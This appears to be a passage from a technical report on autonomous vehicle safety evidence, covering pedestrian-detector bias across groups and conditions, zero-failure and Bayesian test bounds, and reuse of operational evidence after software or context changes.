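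*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) suggests that it is unsafe for an analyst with little data for bad weather to borrow a correction from another detector. The group tested eight detectors on images from four sets of street scenes. The table gives the share of adults the detectors missed.

| Detector | Day | Night | No rain | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 4.5% | 6.8% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
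| ALFNet | 26.5% | 65.1% | 25.0% | 45.1% |
| Average of all eight | 18.8% | 37.7% | 17.9% | 29.1% |

Rain nearly doubled ALFNet's miss rate but had no clear effect on Cascade R-CNN's.

Weather and light may not be the best way to divide the data. *Safety Analysis of Deep Learning based 2D Pedestrian Detectors* (Smajić, 2022) examined 21 factors that might affect six detectors, using simulated images and the CityPersons dataset. Fog, wetness and time of day all affected detection, but the strongest factors included how much of the person was hidden and how sharply their outline stood out from the background. Detection rates fell by about 50% for people with the faintest outlines. A category such as "clear, day" combines people in dark coats against dark walls with people who are easy to see, so its average detection rate may not apply to a street with many dark walls.

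Bad weather can also make a given miss more dangerous. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate that a vehicle travelling at 48 km/h with a reaction time of one second needs 25.8 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 50.7 metres on wet asphalt. The wet-asphalt figure assumes a very slippery road; with twice as much grip, their formula gives 32 metres. In their stop-sign detection tests, which were mostly simulated, fog and a low sun impaired the detectors most. An estimate of h(x) for fog on a wet road therefore has to account for both later detection and longer braking.

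### Differences between pedestrians

Detectors also miss some groups of people more often than others, most consistently children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) tested the 24 best methods from the Caltech benchmark on a different set of images, and all 24 missed children more often than adults. Li and colleagues confirmed this for eight newer detectors, with two people independently labelling the age of 20,115 pedestrians. On average, these detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

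The ratio of children's miss rate to adults' was highest for the detectors that were best at finding adults. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, a rate about five times as high, while PRNet missed 44.7% and 61.3%. A detector can therefore improve overall while children's relative disadvantage grows. One likely cause is that children fill fewer pixels, and detectors tend to miss small figures. The study does not compare children and adults at the same distance from the car, so the gap may be different for people in immediate danger.

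Li and colleagues also report that three detectors no longer had a significant age gap in the rain. This does not mean that rain makes detection fairer, because the average gap was about 21 percentage points with or without rain. The percentages in the paper imply that the rainy images included only 20 children, too few to establish most differences.

The evidence on skin tone is mixed. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* reports that a 2019 study by Wilson and colleagues found 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. In August 2023, Hope's *Self-Driving Cars May Be Biased Against Skin Color, Children* described what appears to be an early version of Li and colleagues' study, which suggested that detectors had more difficulty with darker-skinned people. The final version found almost no overall difference among 3,513 people, with average miss rates of 29.7% for dark skin and 30.2%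 for light skin. The only significant differences were in three detectors, which missed light-skinned people more often. The night-time results are less certain because the percentages imply that those images included only 119 dark-skinned people.

The detectors missed women and men at similar rates by day, but at night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men. Testing only in daylight would not have shown this difference.

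The main problem for disabled people is a lack of data. In a policy brief for a disability-rights organisation, Moura (2022) criticises their absence from the datasets that developers use to train and test automated vehicles. For *Comparison of Deep Object Detectors on a New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset*, Sharma, Hade and Tian collected 2,000 images from the internet in which 16% of the labelled people had a visible disability. All five detectors they trained on these images scored best on disabled people. YOLOX, for example, had an average precision of 0.68 for disabled people, 0.56 for children and 0.52 for elderly people.

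Sharma and colleagues suggest that wheelchairs and walking sticks have regular shapes that are easy to recognise. Their result is consistent with Moura's concern, because it only shows how detectors perform after training on many such images. The scores also depend on assigning each person to the right group. Some detectors found elderly people but classified them as younger adults, which lowers the score even though a car would still brake. The test set had only 196 images. The newer dataset in *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) should allow more detailed tests, since it distinguishes nine categories, including people who use canes, walkers or wheelchairs and people who push wheelchairs.

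The miss rate also depends on which way a person is facing and which parts of the body are hidden. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* measures the miss rates of eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed people seen from the side 3.0 percentage points more often than people facing the car and 6.3 points more often than people facing away. These gaps were at least as large for people who appeared large in the image. Hiding a joint in the lower body, as a parked car might, raised the miss rate by an average of 21 points, compared with 5 points for a part of the head. Errors and danger tend to occur together in these cases, because people seen from the side are often crossing the road and people behind parked cars may be about to.

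### How an average can hide a high risk

Children make up only 2.9% of the people in Li and colleagues' data (591 of 20,115), so Cascade R-CNN's overall miss rate is about 5.8%, close to its 5.1% rate for adults, even though it misses more than a quarter of children. Near a school where 40% of pedestrians were children, the same detector's overall miss rate would be 13.7%.

The same can happen with the probability of harmful failure. Suppose the limit is 10 harmful failures per million encounters, and that children account for 3% of encounters. If the probability is 8 per million for adults and 70 per million for children, the average is

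0.97 × 8 + 0.03 × 70 = 9.9 per million.

The car meets the limit on average risk, although each encounter is almost nine times as risky for a child as for an adult. A regulator could prevent this by setting a separate limit for each group. But if only 3% of encounters involve children, it would take about 33 times as much ordinary driving to collect as many encounters with children as were needed in total to check the average.

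### Situations nobody listed

All these methods assign weights to the situations on a list. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their combined estimate does not account for situations that nobody has encountered or thought of, and that all scenario-based methods share this limitation. The survey *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) found that only 12 of the 186 papers it reviewed discussed uncertainty about the choice and coverage of test scenarios.

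An analyst can at least add an allowance for unlisted situations, as in Salay and colleagues' method. The formula for p then becomes

p = Σ h(x) · P(x) + h_U · P_U,

where the sum covers the listed situations, P_U is the share of encounters outside the list, and h_U is the chance of a harmful failure in them. Without any evidence about h_U, the cautious choice is to set it to 1. If the listed situations contribute 10 harmful failures per million encounters and 1 encounter in 10,000 is outside the list, the upper limit for p is 110 per million. Almost all of this comes from situations about which the analyst knows nothing.

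Driving data can help to estimate P_U. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of encounters. If ten kinds occurred only once in a log of 100,000 encounters, that chance is about 1 in 10,000. The method requires encounters that are independent and typical of deployment, and someone has to recognise the unusual ones. If a labeller files a person in a carnival costume under "clear, day", that encounter will not be counted as new. The method also does not measure how dangerous the new situations will be.

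Encounters drawn at random from actual driving have an advantage over a list of scenarios because they include unlisted situations in the right proportion, and failures in those situations count towards the total. But a situation that occurs once in a million encounters has a 90% chance of being absent from a log of 100,000.

Some gaps come from the definition of the ODD. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues compare test scenarios only with conditions inside the ODD, although they note that the conditions a car meets are often broader. If fog forms during a journey, a car designed only for clear weather is still on the road among pedestrians. The analyst has to count such encounters in P_U, unless separate evidence shows that the car can recognise the fog and stop safely.

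## How much testing supports a given claim?

If p, the probability of harmful failure, is very small, even a long test on encounters drawn at random from real driving may contain no harmful failures. The analyst then has to work out what can be concluded about p from that result.

### The zero-failure bound

If each encounter has the same chance p of a harmful failure, independently of the others, the chance of n encounters without one is

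(1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that p is below some limit, the tester chooses n so that a car exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean record. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. A limit of 1 in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 encounters without a harmful failure. The same rule works for rates. The chance of a clean record over T hours is e^(−λT), so a limit of one failure per million hours requires 3 million failure-free hours.

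A tester can also plan a longer test that tolerates one or two failures. The table shows how much testing a limit of 1 in 100,000 requires, and the chance that cars safer than the limit would pass.

| Failures allowed | Encounters needed | Car twice as safe passes | Car ten times as safe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 39% | 97% |

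The zero-failure test is the shortest, but it rejects most cars that are only twice as safe as required. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017) points out that the tester also has to choose the row in advance. If the tester plans for 300,000 encounters and extends the test to 474,000 after a failure, a car exactly at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

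A car that passes a test at 95% confidence can have much less than a 95% chance of meeting the limit. In an example from Berk and colleagues, only 20% of the systems that developers submit are good enough, and half of those pass. Out of 1,000 systems, 100 good ones pass. If the other 800 are just over the limit, 5% of them, or 40, also pass. Of the 140 approved systems, almost 30% are therefore too dangerous.

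### The infeasibility results

Researchers first used this kind of reasoning to question safety claims about aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours in civil aircraft. They calculate that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a chance of

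t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failure. The program therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again as it has already lasted. To give it an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, engineers would first have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a control program that processes ten inputs a second and must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its chance of failure per input must then be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Waiting for a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

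They also tested the possible shortcut of predicting the final failure rate from the trend as programmers find and repair faults. For one experimental program, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car is at least as safe, it would have to drive

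3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's fleet had then driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode, though the fleets of today have driven far more.

The 275 million figure assumes that every mile carries the same independent risk, that the car and its surroundings do not change, and that nobody dies. It also depends on the chosen confidence level. At 50%, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the requirement falls to 64 million miles.

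Kalra and Paddock regard 275 million miles as a lower limit because it assumes no fatal crashes, and real cars will have some. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80% chance of proving a car safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles if the car were 20% safer, and 215 billion if it were 5% safer.

### Why frames are not independent trials

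The bound requires independent trials, so it matters what a tester counts as a trial. A single camera running at ten frames a second records 300,000 frames in about 8 hours. At 2 encounters an hour, 300,000 encounters take 150,000 hours. Eight hours of driving contain only about 17 encounters, and 17 encounters without a failure support a limit of no better than 1 in 6.

A simple model shows the effect of dependence. Suppose that a fraction p of trials are failures, but failures tend to come in runs, with a correlation r between each trial and the next. After a success, the chance of a failure is then only p(1 − r), so a clean record needs

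n ≈ 3 / (p(1 − r))

trials. With r = 0.9, failures come in runs of about ten, and the tester needs ten times as many trials as with independence.

Berk and colleagues deal with this problem for lidar and radar sensors by counting runs of errors. Rain gusts, a low sun or a poorly reflecting object can cause errors for several seconds, over many measurements in a row. The rate of runs with at least j errors is

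λ_j = λ_(j−1) · P(another error after j − 1 errors in a row).

Suppose a sensor measures 20 times a second and starts one run of errors an hour, and each error has a 50% chance of leading to another. Runs of at least ten errors then occur about once in 500 hours. Because long runs are rare and usually far apart, the group treats them as approximately independent and applies the ordinary statistics to them.

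Conditions that last for hours, such as snow, need different treatment because they change the error rate itself. The group divides test time among weather conditions in proportion to how often each occurs in the region.

Encounters are less closely related than frames, but cars in the same fog or at the same junction can still fail for the same reason. Salako and Muhammad examined how doubt about independence affects a safety claim. In their model, the chance of an error can depend on the outcome of the previous decision, and the assessor is only partly confident that decisions are independent. They calculated the lowest confidence in the claim that the assessor could justify after a record with no errors.

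A longer clean record always increases this confidence if the assessor is certain that decisions are independent. With any doubt about independence, the confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero as the record grows, because an unreliable system whose failures came in rare, very long runs might also produce an extremely long clean record. The surer the assessor is of independence, the longer the record can grow before the confidence starts to fall. Evidence for independence is therefore part of the safety claim, and a tester can strengthen it by sampling encounters from many different days, places and cars.

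### Bayesian estimation

Classical confidence bounds use only the test results. In Bayesian estimation, the assessor also starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believe about the failure rate before the test. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the results:

updated belief in a rate ∝ prior belief in it × probability of the test results at that rate.

Berk and colleagues use a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two parameters, a and b. After x errors in t hours, the parameters become a + x and b + t, and the estimated error rate is

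(a + x) / (b + t).

The prior therefore works roughly like a earlier errors in b earlier hours.

The group's target is less than one safety-relevant sensor error per 10 million hours. With prior parameters a = 1 and b = 0, the test requires 30 million error-free hours, the same as the classical bound. The group prefers the Jeffreys prior (a = 0.5 and b = 0), a standard choice for an assessor who knows nothing in advance, which lowers the requirement to 19.2 million hours. One error in that time would double the 95% limit on the error rate to about two per 10 million hours.

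Both priors are meant to express ignorance, yet the amounts of testing they require differ by almost 11 million hours. When the data contain few or no failures, a seemingly harmless choice of prior can greatly change how much testing is needed.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor can rarely justify a complete prior distribution, but may be able to justify a single statement about it, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Infinitely many priors fit that statement. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) finds the prior that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim and reports that confidence.

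*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies CBI to Kalra and Paddock's question. The claim is that a car's death rate per mile is at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the human rate. Before the road test, the assessor has confidence θ that the rate is no higher than ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, a hundredth of the human rate.

If nobody dies in the test, the least favourable prior has only two possible rates. It gives probability θ to ε, the worst rate that fits the assessor's belief, and 1 − θ to a rate just above p. A car that is barely too dangerous is the hardest kind to detect. After n miles without a death, the confidence in the claim is

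θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Setting this equal to 0.95 gives

n ≈ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

For θ = 0.9, the logarithm is 0.75 and the requirement is 69 million miles, a quarter of the classical figure. For θ = 0.1, the requirement is 476 million miles. An even prior, θ = 0.5, gives 273 million miles, almost the same as the classical figure.

A single death changes the comparison. The least favourable prior now assumes that a good car has the lowest possible death rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile to allow for events such as a burst tyre. A death would be so unlikely in such a car that it counts heavily against the claim. Their formula gives these requirements for the same claim:

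| Method | No deaths | One death |
|---|---|---|
| Classical bound | 275 million miles | 435 million miles |
| CBI, θ = 0.9 | 69 million miles | 1.56 billion miles |
| CBI, θ = 0.1 | 476 million miles | 1.96 billion miles |

With strong prior confidence, one death during testing multiplies the required test mileage by more than 20. The size of this increase depends on the assumed lowest rate, which is hard to measure. Raising that rate to 10⁻¹² reduces the requirement from 1.56 billion miles to about 920 million.

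The result also depends on θ. If an assessor claims 90% prior confidence when the evidence justifies only 50%, then 69 million miles without a death support a confidence of 68%, not 95%. CBI protects against unjustified details in the prior, but not against a mistaken θ. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about how the rates below ε are distributed.

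Zhao and colleagues show that the least favourable prior for the expected death rate differs from the one for confidence in a limit. Using either prior to answer the other question gives results that are too optimistic.

### Logs that do not separate misses from false alarms

CBI gives the most cautious answer only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor supplies. Salako and Muhammad show how omitting a detail can make that answer dangerously optimistic. They again consider a safety monitor that allows or overrides the planner's proposal. Each decision is correct, a false alarm (probability P) or a miss (probability Q), and the safety claim is that the total error probability, P + Q, is below a limit.

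If the log separates k₁ false alarms from k₂ misses in n decisions, the probability of a particular sequence of results is

P^k₁ · Q^k₂ · (1 − P − Q)^(n − k₁ − k₂).

If the log records only that k errors occurred, the probability is

(P + Q)^k · (1 − P − Q)^(n − k).

In their example, the assessor is 90% confident before the test that the monitor makes at most 1.09 errors per 10 billion decisions, and assumes that P and Q are each at least 10⁻¹⁵. The monitor makes enough correct decisions to support some limit with 95% confidence, and then makes one error, here a miss. The table shows how many more correct decisions would restore the 95% confidence, calculated with their formulas.

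| Correct decisions before the miss | Limit supported (errors per 10 billion decisions) | Further decisions, error type unknown | Further decisions, error type known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 million | 109 | 1.4 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.84 | 56 billion | 160 billion |
| 900 billion | 1.10 | 9 billion | 14,000 billion |

The last row is close to an example in the paper. In that row, the requirement calculated from the less detailed log is about 1,500 times too small. At ten decisions a second, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day would take 25 days to make 9 billion decisions and more than a century to make 14,000 billion.

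The reason is that almost all of a good monitor's errors might be false alarms. Such a monitor would have a low total error rate and would hardly ever miss, so one miss is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. An assessor who knows only that some error occurred cannot draw this conclusion, because even a good monitor would be expected to raise an occasional false alarm. Leaving out the type of error therefore removes the least favourable explanation from the calculation.

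The problem is worse if the assessor assumes a minimum only for the total, P + Q, and not for each type. A good monitor might then have zero probability of missing, so a single miss reduces the lowest justifiable confidence to zero, and further testing cannot raise it.

A simple log is not always misleading, because both kinds of log give the same result if no errors occur. The results also differ little in the first row. The gap in the last row is enormous because the claimed limit is within 1% of the target that the assessor already believed in. Salako and Muhammad describe their numbers as illustrative and do not convert them into accident rates.

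If the types of error are unknown, one recommendation is to calculate the confidence for every possible combination and use the lowest result. For two errors, the combinations are two misses, two false alarms, or one of each. Recording each error's type is better, and an assessor needs the types anyway to estimate harm.

### Is demonstration impossible?

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, as measured by deaths and injuries. Whether they are right depends on the target and the size of the fleet. The table shows how long 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day at an average of 20 miles per hour, would need to complete a failure-free test.

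| Claim, with 95% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|
| One harmful failure per 100,000 encounters, at 2 encounters an hour | 15 days |
| One harmful failure per million hours | 300 days |
| Human death rate of 2013 | 3.8 years |
| One failure per billion hours | About 820 years |

A large operator can drive enough to support the first two claims. It can also drive enough to support the third, but the evidence would come too late to justify putting the fleet on the road, because the public bears the risk while the cars collect the evidence. The software would also have to stay the same for almost four years. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires a reliability claim to be based on tests of the same software version, although some methods can give partial credit for tests of an earlier version.

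One reply to the infeasibility results is that assessors have evidence beyond the test record. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence θ on evidence such as simulation and the verification of a simple backup system that can stop the car safely. They also suggest estimating θ from similar systems that passed the same checks, by finding what share later proved safe.

Littlewood and Strigini had already examined this last kind of evidence. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds the next time is

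(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Reaching θ = 0.9 in this way takes eight earlier systems, all successful. In the CBI example, success means a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and confirming this for one system would take about 27 billion miles without a death. A track record is therefore unlikely to justify the prior that reduces the test to 69 million miles. The justification has to come mainly from a backup system simple enough to verify, and from evidence that the backup works when the main system fails.

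Prior evidence is more useful when the reliability target is modest. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles for restricted sites such as farms, where the limit might be one failure per 1,000 miles. With 90% prior confidence that the failure rate is ten times lower than that limit, the test requires about 830 failure-free miles, compared with 3,000 under the classical bound.

Another reply is to count events more frequent than deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate how far a car must drive without each kind of event to show that its rate is no higher than human drivers' rate. The last column gives the assumption needed to draw a conclusion about deaths.

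| Event | Miles without one | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 275 million | None |
| Reported injury | 3.9 million | One death per 71 injuries, as for human drivers |
| Reported crash | 1.6 million | One death per 174 crashes, as for human drivers |

An automated car may have a different ratio of fatal crashes to all crashes. If it avoided most minor collisions but sometimes failed to see a pedestrian at full speed, it would crash less often, but a larger share of its crashes would be fatal. People fail to report many minor crashes, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that puts the true human crash rate at 382 per 100 million miles, about twice the reported 190. If a developer records every crash of its own cars and compares them with reported human crashes, the cars will look worse than they are.

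Severe perception errors are even more frequent, and testers can count them without waiting for a collision. To estimate the collision rate, they then multiply the rate of these errors by the chance that one leads to a collision, which Oboril and colleagues put at 19.9% for missed cars on motorways. If that figure is wrong, the estimated collision rate is wrong by the same proportion, however many perception errors the testers count.

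Disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from the software, are the most widely reported proxy for harmful failures and one of the least reliable. Using them assumes that drivers take over whenever the car is about to cause harm and at no other time. Zhao and colleagues point out that drivers also take over because they are nervous or uncomfortable, and that the driver and the car may both miss a danger that happens to cause no harm. As the software improves, drivers may trust it more and watch less closely, so disengagements could fall partly because drivers miss more of the car's mistakes. A company under pressure to report fewer disengagements might also reduce the number without making the car safer.

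Even a real downward trend in disengagements does not show that the current version is safe, because the latest update may have introduced a new fault. Zhao and colleagues therefore use such trends to plan further testing, not to decide whether a car is safe enough. They think the trends might also help form the prior for CBI, if analysts first remove unnecessary takeovers from the data and add the dangers that drivers missed.

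## Does old evidence count after a change of software or place?

A failure probability applies to one version of the software and one deployment distribution, and fleets often change both. Every software update, equipment change or extension of the operating area can weaken predictions from past crash data, according to *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*. If 1,000 cars need 300 days to support a claim of at most one harmful failure per million hours, a developer that updates the software every month will replace each version before its test is finished.

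One option after a change is to discard the old evidence. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, past operation counts as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions of use. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) consider this too strict in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, because small changes can greatly reduce reliability but rarely do. The opposite option is to reuse all the old evidence as if nothing had changed. In the invented example at the start of this report, moving the same cars to mostly evening work raised the probability of harmful failure from 10 to 34 per million encounters, so an estimate based on the daytime record would have been far too low.

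Reusing old evidence in full can mislead even if the new version is certain to be better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that an assessor who uses the old system's reliability distribution as the prior for the new one will be too optimistic after failure-free tests. Suppose the old version is equally likely to be perfect or to fail in half of all encounters, and the update reduces any such fault to one failure per 1,000 encounters. After 100 failure-free encounters, there is still a 48% chance that the new version has the smaller fault, because a system with that fault usually passes 100 encounters. An assessor using the old prior would be almost certain that the new version is perfect.

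### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, look for a middle way using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which reports the lowest confidence consistent with what an assessor can justify. In their example, a car with unchanged software has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer. The evidence consists of failure-free scenarios, which are short stretches of driving. The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, and begins with three beliefs:

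- 80% confidence that the winter failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000.
- 80% confidence that the summer failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000.
- 90% confidence that the summer probability is no higher than the winter one.

Difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving, which supports the last belief. The 90% is a judgement and does not follow from those two figures.

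The group reports that adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios to 200 failure-free summer ones raises confidence in the claim from 0.844 to about 0.899. It estimates that 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones.

The two confidence figures are higher than the stated beliefs justify. The following prior satisfies all three beliefs but gives confidences of only 0.827 and 0.847, and the lowest justifiable confidence cannot be higher than the confidence a permitted prior gives.

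| Winter failure probability | Summer failure probability | Prior chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 (always fails) | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |

This prior comes from Salako and colleagues' earlier solution to the same kind of problem. By its formula, 1,000 winter scenarios count as much as about 160 summer ones, which still supports the main conclusion that old evidence counts, but much less than new evidence.

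The prior also explains why the gain levels off. Failure-free winter driving makes it less likely that the car is too dangerous in both seasons, which raises confidence. But it cannot count against a car that is perfect in winter and too dangerous in summer. Eventually this possibility outweighs the others, and more good news from winter lowers confidence in summer:

| Failure-free winter scenarios | Confidence after 200 summer scenarios |
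|---|---|
| 0 | 0.827 |
| 1 | 0.807 |
| 1,000 | 0.847 |
| 2,200 | 0.858 |
| 10,000 | 0.755 |

The small drop after one winter scenario has a similar cause. The stated beliefs allow for a car that always fails in winter but is safe in summer. That possibility is absurd, but it counted in favour of the claim until the winter scenario ruled it out.

Salako and colleagues also apply the method to a death rate. In their example, an assessor is 90% confident, for each of two cities, that the car causes at most one death per 10 billion miles there, and 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous than the first. The assessor wants to claim with 95% confidence that the car causes at most one death per 100 million miles in the second city. If the assessor ignored the first city, the car would need to drive 75.5 million miles in the second without a death. Under their formula, it would need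 about 17 million if it had already driven 460 million miles without a death in the first city, but about 112 million if it had driven 10 billion there without one.

### A stronger form of "no worse"

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, remove this odd effect with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be 90% confident that summer is no worse whatever the winter failure probability is. A perfect winter record then no longer makes a bad summer more likely. As the old evidence grows without limit, the lowest justifiable confidence approaches

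φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where φ is the confidence that the new situation is no worse, n is the number of new failure-free scenarios, p is the claimed limit and ε is the stricter level (here 1 in 10,000). In the seasonal example, the ceiling is 0.915 with 200 summer scenarios and 0.9 with none. However long the winter record, it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is really no worse.

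For a change of season, this belief is reasonable if the car fails more often in difficult scenarios than in easy ones, and if each type of scenario is equally dangerous in both seasons. The fall in the failure probability is then

(0.14 − 0.09) × (failure probability in difficult scenarios − failure probability in easy ones),

which is positive whatever the two probabilities are. The argument fails if an "easy" summer scenario differs from an easy winter one, for example because more children are playing near the road.

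### One failure rate or several

The seasonal method still gives the car a single failure probability for each season. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, criticises methods that treat a car as a "black box" with one accident rate per mile, because the rate changes with the mix of driving conditions. Popov estimates a separate rate for each condition and the share of miles driven in each. For each rate, Popov adds the fleet's new accidents and miles to the equivalent counts in the prior, as Berk and colleagues do for sensor errors. The new miles also update the shares, and the overall rate is the average of the separate rates, weighted by those shares.

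In Popov's invented example, five cars drive 500 miles without an accident. The table shows the average estimates before and after, calculated from Popov's inputs.

| Condition | Accidents per 1,000 miles, before | After | Share of miles, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.64 | 4.67 | 10% | 23% |
| 2 | 2.49 | 2.16 | 10% | 22% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.24 | 40% | 25% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.86 | 30% | 18% |
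| 5 | 2.49 | 2.15 | 10% | 12% |
| Overall | 2.29 | 2.45 | 100% | 100% |

Every condition now looks safer, but the overall estimate is worse because the cars spent much more time than expected in the most dangerous condition. Before the drive, confidence that the overall rate was at most 2 per 1,000 miles was 0.41. The black-box calculation raises it to 0.56, while the calculation by condition lowers it to 0.36.

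CBI is also too optimistic, but by less than Popov reports. Popov calculates a confidence of 0.54 using a 41% prior probability that the rate is at most 1 per 1,000 miles, but Popov's own prior puts that probability at only 3%. With the correct values, CBI gives a confidence of about 0.42. This is still higher than 0.36, but most of the excess is gone.

The result also depends on why the cars drove the 500 miles where they did, so an assessor needs to find out. If the miles reflect how customers will use the cars, the assessor should update the shares. If the developer chose hard routes for testing, the assessor should leave the shares as they were, and the overall estimate falls to 1.95 per 1,000 miles.

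Estimating a separate accident rate for each driving condition makes it possible to apply old evidence to a new place. In *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025), a developer estimates these rates from the whole fleet's miles, then weights them by the conditions expected in a new region or recorded by an individual car. With the updated rates in the table, a region with 10% of its miles in condition 1, 40% in condition 3, and 20%, 25% and 5% in the others would have about 2.0 accidents per 1,000 miles. Swapping the shares for conditions 1 and 3 would raise the figure to 3.0. The method helps little with conditions the fleet has never driven in, such as polar weather.

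It also assumes that driving in one condition provides no evidence about the others. This is too pessimistic if the same fault causes accidents in several conditions. A black-box model instead treats each mile as if the car had driven it in every condition. Popov suggests modelling the dependence between the rates in different conditions, but doesn't say how an assessor would justify the strength of that dependence.

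### Growing a fleet in steps

A developer can also limit how much future driving the old evidence has to support. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how much further a fleet can drive before its chance of an accident exceeds an accepted level. The paper calls this distance the confidence horizon. Each accident-free period extends it, which allows the operator to add cars.

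The method begins with a prior confidence P that the car has no dangerous faults. If the operator wants to drive k times as far as the fleet has already driven, the chance of doing so without an accident is at least the minimum of

[P + (1 − P)uᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)u],

where u is the chance that a faulty car would have survived the driving so far. For P = 0.8 and k = 3, the minimum is about 0.9, when u is about 0.6. A much more dangerous car would probably have crashed already, and a much less dangerous one would probably not crash soon.

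With 80% prior confidence and an accepted accident risk of 10% per step, the operator can therefore plan up to three times as much driving as the fleet has completed. Bishop and colleagues give an example that starts with one test car:

| Month | Cars | Total car-months completed | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the 39 car-months last 4.3 months. In the first month, the guaranteed limit on the risk is 20% instead of 10%, because no driving evidence exists yet. Accepting at most a 5% risk per step would reduce the multiple from three to slightly less than one.

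The group's example assumes 80% confidence in at most one accident per 100 million km, because nobody can be 80% confident that a car for public roads has no dangerous faults at all. At that accident rate, and at 10,000 km per car per month, 100 car-months would add only about a 1% risk of an accident, which is small enough to ignore. The approximation fails for larger fleets, because even acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents. A single accident also wipes out all the confidence built up with this version of the method.

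A growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so a horizon of k times the past driving lasts (√(k + 1) − 1) times the period already completed. With k = 3, one accident-free year covers one more year, instead of the three it would cover for a fleet of constant size. The calculation also assumes that the new cars drive in the same mix of conditions and that the software does not change.

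### After a network is retrained

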